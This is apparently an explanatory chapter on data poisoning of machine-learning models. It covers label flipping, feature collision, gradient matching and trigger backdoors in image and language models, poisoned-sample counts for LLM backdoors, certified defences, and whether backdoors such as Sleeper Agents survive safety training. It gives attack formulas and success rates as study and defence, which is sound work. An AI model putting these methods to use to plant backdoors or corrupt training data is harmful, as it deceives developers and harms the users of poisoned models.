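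Koh and Liang turned the formula into an attack by using it to work out which pixel changes in a training image would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. They took Inception, a pretrained image network, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photos. Altering one training photo flipped the prediction on 57% of 591 test photos, with each test photo attacked separately. Altering ten training photos flipped all but one of the 591 predictions. The experiment measured how sensitive training is, but an attacker couldn't have uploaded the altered photos as ordinary 8-bit image files because the changes were smaller than the rounding in that format.

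Their paper also has evidence of harm to subgroups. In one test, altering a single training image made the model misclassify 16 of 30 photos of the same dog in different poses. In another, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The training set of about 20,000 patients included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test set. They designed this as a debugging exercise, but an attacker who could delete 0.1% of the records could do the same. Because the data included so few children, overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect these errors.

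### Label flipping

Label flipping takes the least skill. The attacker leaves an input as it is and changes its label, so that a picture of a shirt is labeled "boot". This requires the ability to change labels but no knowledge of the model. Training measures error against the label provided and has no independent way to check it, so a wrong label on a clear image produces a large loss and a large change to the parameters. A person who looked at the image and its label would spot the mistake immediately.

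Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much random flips lower the overall accuracy of simple classifiers. They used 8,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 8,000 of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) separate classes with straight boundaries, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

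| Classifier | Images | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Digits | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Linear SVM | Digits | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| Random forest | Digits | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Logistic regression | Clothing | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Linear SVM | Clothing | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
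| Random forest | Clothing | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

The random forest always lost less than one percentage point, even with 20% of its labels wrong. Khan and Abusaqer ran everything with a single random seed, so differences of about a point, such as the linear SVM's slight recovery between 10% and 20% wrong labels on clothing, may be chance.

Random label flips are a weak attack because they spread the errors over many wrong labels. At a 20% flip rate, 80% of the images of a given digit still have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2%. An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. In the experiment by Sosnin and colleagues, a handful of well-chosen flips among 100 points badly distorted the classifier's boundary.

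### Feature collision

The remaining attacks aim to cause particular errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted to make a network misclassify one chosen image without changing any labels. In an image network, the earlier layers turn pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the picture's contents, and the last layer uses those numbers to draw a boundary between the classes. The attack relies on the fact that two images that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features.

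The attacker picks a target image t, say a particular aeroplane, and a base image b from the class they want it mistaken for, say a frog. With φ(x) for the features of image x, they compute:

poison = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + λ‖x − b‖²

The first term makes the poison's features match those of the aeroplane. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the frog, and λ sets the balance between the two. A human labeller therefore sees a frog and labels it correctly, which makes this a clean-label poison. During training, the last layer has to put the poison on the frog side of its boundary. The aeroplane has nearly the same features, so it ends up on the frog side too, although it was never in the training set.

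The attacker needs to know the network's feature layers and their parameters, but not the rest of the training data. This is realistic when a developer downloads a public pretrained network and retrains only the last layer, a common form of transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on the same dog and fish images that Koh and Liang had used. They repeated the attack for 1,099 target images, adding one poisoned image each time, and it always worked. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

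The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers shouldn't expect 100% success in general.

"Poison Frogs!" reports that the attack became much harder when all the network's layers were retrained. A single poisoned frog image failed because the early layers adjusted until its features looked like a frog's again, and the network still classified the target aeroplane correctly. The attack then used 50 poisons made from different base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target at up to 30% opacity. This made the network classify about 60% of target birds as dogs. It also worked on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of those the network had been least sure about. The network was small even for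 2018 and only 74.5% accurate without poison.

### Gradient matching

Many developers train the whole network from random starting values, which leaves the attacker no fixed features to aim at. Geiping and colleagues aimed at the training steps instead. If the attacker could put the target image into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would steer the model towards the error. Call that gradient g_t. A mislabelled image is easy to spot, so they searched for small changes to correctly labelled images that would give those images' combined gradient, g_p, the same direction:

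minimise 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training step of size α on the poisoned images changes the parameters by −α g_p, which changes the loss on the wrongly labelled target by about −α (g_t · g_p). As long as the dot product is positive, each step that helps the model classify the poisoned images correctly also brings it closer to making the error the attacker wants.

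The attacker computes both gradients on one model already trained on clean data, and hopes they stay aligned for the different parameters the developer's model takes on during training. Geiping and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The overall training gradient stayed positively aligned with the attacker's goal throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data the alignment soon turned negative, meaning that ordinary training worked against the error the attacker wanted.

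The attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its random starting values or the order of the data. Each poisoned image looks like the original with faint noise, because the method limits the change to any pixel to, for example, 8 or 16 out of 255 brightness levels. The labels are correct and validation accuracy barely changes, so neither a quick look at the images nor a standard test reveals the attack.

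Developers routinely use data augmentation, which randomly crops, shifts and mirrors images during training, and this can destroy carefully placed noise. Augmentation cut an attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not accounted for it, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while designing the poison. These figures come from ten target images, each tested on eight newly trained networks with 1% of the training data poisoned.

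The method was also fast enough to use on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos. Poisoning it took under four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 levels, the attack worked 80% of the time on ResNet-18, a widely used network. The attackers allowed changes of up to 32 levels against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture they didn't know. The label they wanted was the top guess in one run out of five and among the top five guesses in every run.

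### Backdoors

Feature collision and gradient matching each target an input chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. The attacker plants the backdoor with patched and relabelled training images, which look odd but can be made without solving an optimisation problem or knowing the model's parameters.

Training picks up the association easily because nothing in the clean data counteracts it. In MNIST, the pixels in the bottom right corner are always dark, with a value of zero. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a pixel's weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so the clean images don't change the weights for that corner. If the attacker's images have a bright spot there, only those images change the weights. Changing these weights doesn't affect the loss on clean data, which makes this the extreme case of a flat direction in that loss. A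 neural network isn't linear, but training can similarly make a few of its units respond to a feature that no clean example uses.

Gu and colleagues looked inside their backdoored networks and found units that responded specifically to the trigger. In the digit classifier, these were filters in the first layer. In a traffic-sign detector, they were groups of units in a later layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

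BadNets used a single bright pixel as the trigger for handwritten digits and tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. For traffic signs, the triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

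Average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to the original 90%, but with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. In some of the digit experiments, the team also had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which a malicious trainer could do but someone who only contributes data could not.

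Khan and Abusaqer (2026) modeled an attacker closer to that weaker one. They left the training procedure unchanged and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the images by adding a white 3 × 3 square in the corner and changing the label to class 0. They measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model put in class 0. It was between 96.7% and 100% for every classifier, dataset and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points on digits and 3.3 on clothing.

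The random forest was among the easiest models to backdoor, even though random label flips had barely affected it. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it classified every digit with the trigger as class 0, and its accuracy on clean digits rose slightly. Random flips cancel out when the trees vote, but backdoor examples all push the trees toward the same rule. A model's tolerance for noisy labels therefore doesn't indicate how well it resists a backdoor.

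These conditions are easy for an attacker because the trigger is obvious and at least 400 of the 8,000 images are poisoned. Researchers have tested language models with much smaller amounts of poisoned data.

### The attacks under standard conditions

By 2020, papers on clean-label attacks were reporting high success rates, each under its own conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that many of these results depended on unrealistic settings. They rebuilt four of the attacks in roughly their original form, then ran them and two newer attacks under the same rules. An attacker could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8 brightness levels, targets were chosen at random, and each test had 100 trials.

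| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not rebuilt | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
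| Gradient matching | not rebuilt | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Convex polytope and bullseye polytope refine feature collision by surrounding the target's features with several poisoned examples. The two backdoor attacks hide their triggers in training images that keep their correct labels.

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the original conditions one at a time to see what had made the attacks look strong. Adding ordinary data augmentation cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. When they mirrored the target image, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time, which is a serious problem for an attacker if a camera might see the object from a different angle. Several papers had also reported results for networks retrained on the same images used for pretraining, which isn't transfer learning in the usual sense. Some of the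 supposedly clean poisons were so distorted that a person could no longer tell what they showed.

Feature collision was designed mainly for attacks on pretrained networks, so judging it by networks trained from scratch is a little unfair. But its success rate was only 22% even when the attacker knew the exact network and the developer retrained just the last layer. Bullseye polytope remained effective in that setting but lost nearly all its effectiveness when the attacker did not know the network. Knowledge of the victim's network made more difference than the choice between these methods.

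The objection doesn't apply to backdoors like those of Gu and colleagues, because the benchmark allowed only small pixel changes and required correct labels. An attacker who can relabel images and add a visible patch has an easier job, as the 2026 results on simple classifiers confirm.

Gradient matching held up best on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network they had used to design the poison, 36% on a similar type and 8% on VGG11, a quite different type, for an average of 30%. Designing the poison against six networks covering all three types at once raised the average to 41% and the VGG11 result to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore partly compensate by designing the poison against several. On TinyImageNet, a larger benchmark, bullseye polytope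 succeeded in 44% of trials on networks trained from scratch and gradient matching in 32%, but with only 25 trials each, the difference could be due to chance.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the habit of describing an attack's strength by the percentage of data it poisons. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates rose and fell with no consistent trend.

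## How much poisoned data an attack needs

How dangerous an attack on a language model looks depends on whether the dose is stated as a percentage or a count. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 long web pages. Developers train larger models on more text, so at a fixed percentage the attacker would have to plant more with each generation of models. But if a fixed number of pages is enough, the attacker's task stays the same size as the corpus grows, and the larger corpus offers more places to plant them.

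### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds.

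The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it on a pretrained model without further training. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable each token of a text is on average and is very high for random text. For 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

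| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600M model | Share of tokens, 13B model | Result at every model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No working backdoor |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Perplexity rises by more than 200 |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.00032% | Perplexity rises by more than 200 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest corpus. That was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model. On the smallest model, 100 documents failed even though they made up almost nine times that share of its training data, so a fixed percentage threshold can't explain both results.

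The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published charts with its summary. They show that the 7B and 13B models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600M model needed about 150 to 250, and with 250 its backdoor ended up weaker than those of the other three models. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

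Souly and colleagues then varied the mixture more widely, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining from a version its developers had published from halfway through training, and planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

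But how the poison was distributed also mattered. Training processes examples in batches and updates the parameters once per batch, and the attack was less efficient when each batch contained more poison. When the team poisoned whole batches, the attack took about four of them, or some 4,000 examples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update includes.

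It is therefore unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, tokens or updates. Anthropic points out that someone who could get one page into a corpus could make that page longer. The planted web comments that Graf and colleagues studied were about 37 words long, or roughly 50 tokens. If the number of tokens matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, rather than 250, to match 420,000 tokens. At the 4% survival rate from that study, the attacker would have to post around 210,000 comments.

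The result also covers a limited range of models and behaviours. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, although commercial developers often use far more. Gibberish is easy to plant, and Souly and colleagues, like Anthropic, leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as writing insecure code. Experiments on agents have used much larger doses. The highest dose in one set of runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) was 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens.

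### The count in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so researchers can vary them with less compute. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

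They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service, this time to answer in German when the trigger appeared. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate. In the best-fitting formula, the required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Other formulas would fit the same points, though, so this one shouldn't be used to extrapolate to much larger datasets.

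Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and cutting it to one sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The position of the poison in the Llama training set also mattered. Poison worked best when spread evenly and mostly failed when placed entirely at the beginning. When placed at the end, about 100 poisoned examples worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but not if it shrank during training, as it does in many real training runs.

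*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern with a much higher threshold. It describes 161 attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to make hidden tool calls, in which the agent uses an external program without being asked. An attempt counted as a success if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

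The clean examples in these runs kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour could appear without the trigger, so a defender could catch it without knowing what the trigger was. An attacker who controls only part of a small fine-tuning set therefore has to supply enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour, but not so many that it appears on ordinary inputs.

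The thresholds of 50 to 90 and 750 to 1,000 show that 250 isn't a general constant. They come from different models, behaviours and definitions of success, so they don't show how the amount of poisoned data needed grows with complexity. The share of the data that is poisoned also matters in some settings. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites work on preference training, in which people's choices between answers guide the model. In that work, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request.

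### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data makes a poisoning attack work. If the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack works, adding clean data should at worst make no difference to the defender.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

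Subliminal learning explains how the German lists can carry a trait that no reader would see in them. A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even from data unrelated to those traits, usually when both models started from the same parameters. Subliminal learning does not explain the effect of the clean lists, which came from a model without the German trait.

Clarke and colleagues ruled out the extra training steps that come with more data as the explanation. When they trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, they still got no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. When they removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

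The effect also appeared without subliminal learning:

| Model and poison | Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it, number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, obsolete bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, answers that cheat on a task | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
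| Small digit classifier, patched images | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, the 600 poisoned answers gave outdated names from an 1838 book, and the 20,000 clean answers gave names from the same book that are still used. The cheating experiment used a fixed total of 970 examples, so the mixture that produced the higher rate contained a fifth as much poison. The effect in this experiment was much smaller than in the others, and the untrained model already gave bad answers 4.3% of the time.

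The digit classifier shows most clearly how clean data affects an attack. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. A network could fit these by learning either that such shapes are sevens or that the patch means seven. Adding 9,000 unpatched images of 0 to 4 with their correct labels rules out the first explanation. The network then relied on the patch, even for digits the attacker had never poisoned. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the attack's success rate to 6.2%, because those images didn't help separate the two explanations.

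### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues describe this ambiguity with ridge regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. The features are the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. Let u be the part of the planted trait that the model attributes to the task, and v the part it attributes to the trigger. The fit amounts to:

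choose u and v to minimise n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v²

Each of the n_p poisoned examples contains both features and the trait, so the first term is smallest when u and v add up to 1, regardless of how the total is split between them. The n_c clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push u towards zero. q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c are the penalties for moving away from the original model. c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of the prompt and would need a large weight to have the same effect as the whole task.

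An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task. The strength of the trait in the answer is therefore v, and solving the problem gives:

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

With a = 50, c = 1,500 and fully matching clean data, which are the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | Strength of the trait (v) |
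|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, attributing the poisoned examples to the task carries a lower penalty than attributing them to the name, so the model learns almost nothing about Michael. Clean data makes the penalty for attributing them to the task high. The attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, because with only a few, c/n_p stays large however much clean data the developer adds, as the last two rows show. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists and Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand.

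The formula is wrong for large datasets that are entirely poisoned. It keeps v below about 0.03 no matter how many poisoned examples there are, but Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The formula also doesn't account for the training algorithm, and the German backdoor disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced the usual one. In very diluted mixtures, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

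These experiments used small models and deliberately constructed datasets, and nearly all the language-model runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A developer's ordinary clean data may also be too different from the poison to help the attacker. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, although general instruction data had some effect in the cheating experiment. In Souly and colleagues' Llama training sets, every poisoned request already came with a close contrast, a harmful request that had no trigger and got a refusal. They varied the amount of unrelated harmless data, so their result is compatible with this one.

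The finding is a problem for developers who check datasets one at a time. A developer could fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset, find no backdoor, and approve the dataset. The same dataset could then plant a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data from another supplier.

### False facts and general damage

Some attacks don't need a trigger. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). The roughly 2,000 generated articles cost around $5 and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the difference. The team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles.

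That estimate assumes that the share has to stay constant. Souly and colleagues' result might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough, but they tested a trigger that clean text never contains. A false claim about vaccines competes with accurate text on the same subject, and a larger corpus contains more of that text. The share may well matter here, though probably as a share of the text about vaccines rather than of the whole corpus.

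The share also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grows. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using poison that followed a trigger with either random characters or French. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with a matching clean model. For each model and stage of training, the damage roughly followed a power law:

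damage ≈ C εᵃ

Standard theory predicts that a is 2. To first order, poisoning moves the parameters in proportion to ε, as in the earlier formula for a small dose. Clean training ends at the bottom of the clean loss curve, where it is flat, so a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance, and therefore to ε².

In the earlier example with the model y = θx, raising the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the change in θ, from about 0.018 to 0.035. The average clean loss, ½(θ − 1)², roughly quadruples, from 0.00016 to 0.00063. If real models behaved like this, general damage would quickly become negligible as the poisoned share fell.

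Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. Early stopping explains part of this. If training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, the loss still has a slope, so the poison can add damage in proportion to ε. But this gives an exponent of 1, and the larger models tended towards exponents between 1 and 2.

The proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of any example to a cut-off τ. A low cut-off discards information from rare clean examples, causing an error that shrinks like τ^(−β) as the cut-off rises. A high cut-off gives the poison more influence, causing an error that grows like ετ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison. The two errors balance when τ is proportional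 to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and because damage is the square of the error, it follows:

damage ∝ ε^(2β/(β+γ))

If extreme examples are very rare, β is large and the exponent returns to 2. If they are common, the exponent is smaller. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. When data is plentiful, every parameter is affected by a few poisoned examples among many clean ones. When data is scarce, most parameters aren't affected by any poisoned examples, but a single one can overwhelm the few clean examples for the parameter it does affect.

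| Case | Exponent | Damage after cutting the poisoned share to one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | One ten-thousandth |
| Heavy-tailed model, plentiful data | 1 | One hundredth |
| Heavy-tailed model, scarce data | 0.5 | One tenth |

The heavy-tailed figures apply to one setting, where the chance of an example more extreme than u falls as 1/u². In that setting, when data is scarce, filtering out 99% of the poison would still leave a tenth of the damage.

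Language models don't have an explicit cut-off, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as one. Training fits the steep directions of the loss first and the flat ones, where poison has the most leverage, later. They measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail their theory requires. They also assume that real training runs last about as long as it takes the two errors to balance, and they present the link to language models as a hypothesis. They used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor experiments did, so the power law may not hold for shares as small as 0.00016%.

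A backdoor's success can therefore depend on the number of poisoned samples, while general damage depends on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured how models behave after a trigger that appears only in the poisoned samples, and Halder and colleagues measured average quality on text without a trigger.

### Proving that an attack is too small

These experiments show that certain amounts of poisoned data are enough for an attack to succeed, but a failed attack doesn't prove that an amount is safe, because a cleverer attacker might succeed with it. A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a stated size.

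The most widely used method is partition aggregation. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Suppose 34 of 50 models classify an email as spam and 16 as legitimate. Each poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Eight insertions could narrow the vote to 26 to 24, and a ninth could tie it. The developer can therefore guarantee the spam classification against any eight insertions, however ties are broken.

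The guarantee holds for any poison, however the attacker designed it, as long as adding an example leaves all the others in their existing parts. Developers can ensure this by assigning each example to a part according to a hash of its own content. Editing an example can change its hash and move it to another part, so one edit can affect two models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked records, where examples aren't independent, by placing each link or label in exactly one part.

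A certificate applies to one answer, so other emails with closer votes would have weaker guarantees or none. It also guarantees only that poisoning within the limit didn't change the answer. The answer could still be wrong if the models would have made the same mistake without any poison.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 50 models learns from only 2% of the data. Training them needn't take much more total computation, since each example goes to one model, but every query has to run through all 50. Even a unanimous vote of 50 can withstand only 24 insertions. To withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting the study's largest corpus among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest corpus in the study. Voting would also be harder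 with a chatbot's free-form answers than with a choice between spam and legitimate.

The standard calculation is pessimistic because it assumes a single poisoned example always changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can tolerate. In the email example, an attacker has to change nine votes to force a tie. If each model could withstand two wrong labels, the attacker would need at least 27 label changes instead of nine. With sturdy individual models, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. Using fewer, larger parts also reduces the loss of accuracy.

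That method can compute exact guarantees in time that grows manageably with problem size, but only for sufficiently wide neural networks, which have very many units in each layer. It also covers only changed labels, so it offers no guarantee against planted documents or altered images. Similar guarantees for networks of ordinary width remain future work.

Sosnin and colleagues certify ordinary training without dividing the data or assuming a very wide network. Their method is sound, meaning that it never gives a false guarantee, and complete, meaning that it finds every true guarantee. But it is limited, as their label-flipping experiment suggests, and they achieved exact certification only for small linear models. Older methods scale better by calculating a range that must contain the parameters after each training step. These ranges are sound but can widen during training until they include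 so many possible models that the guarantee is useless.

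## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Most of the poison an outsider can plant reaches a language model during pretraining. The developer then trains the model several more times before anyone uses it, usually on data that outsiders can't write to, so the planted behaviour has to last through stages the attacker can neither see nor influence. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can backdoor a newly pretrained model, but they didn't test whether the backdoor lasts through realistic post-training.

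| Later stage | What the model trains on | What would weaken a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | An example with the trigger and a normal answer |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | A pair in which the planted behaviour is the worse answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at a task, each with a score | An attempt in which the model misbehaves and scores badly |

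Clean data rarely provides the conditions needed to remove planted behaviour. Reinforcement learning, for example, can penalise a malicious command only if the model issues one during training, and a backdoored model is unlikely to issue one on tasks without the trigger.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of input x and w holds the weights. With squared error, training on a clean example changes the weights by:

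Δw = −α × (error on x) × φ(x)

Here α is the size of the training step. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of some clean example's features. If the trigger's features, φ(t), are at right angles to the features of every clean example, then Δw · φ(t) is zero, and the model responds to the trigger exactly as before, however long the clean training lasts. For example, clean MNIST images never change the weights for the dark corner pixels.

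Clean training can hide a backdoor without removing it, by changing how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. Suppose a model answers a harmful request when the prompt's total score is above zero. After pretraining, the request scores −1 and the trigger scores +3, so the model answers when both are present. Safety training then lowers the request's score to −5. The total is now −2 and the model refuses, although the trigger still scores +3. On this account, a backdoor that directly opposes what post-training teaches should be harder to keep working than one whose behaviour post-training doesn't address.

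Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would eventually erase an unused association. But developers often use little of it after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used no weight decay in supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and in reinforcement learning it shrank each weight by about two ten-millionths of its value per update.

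Real networks are nonlinear and use the same parameters for many different inputs, so clean training may disturb a backdoor by accident. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining tests

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and the backdoors remained after safety training on clean data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that this attack took place entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. It's unclear who would have that kind of access to a developer's training run at that stage. Fine-tuning a finished model may also plant a behaviour differently from scattering documents through a pretraining corpus.

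Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots, all different from the format the team used later. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

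| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result after both later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Repeats its own prompt after a trigger | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
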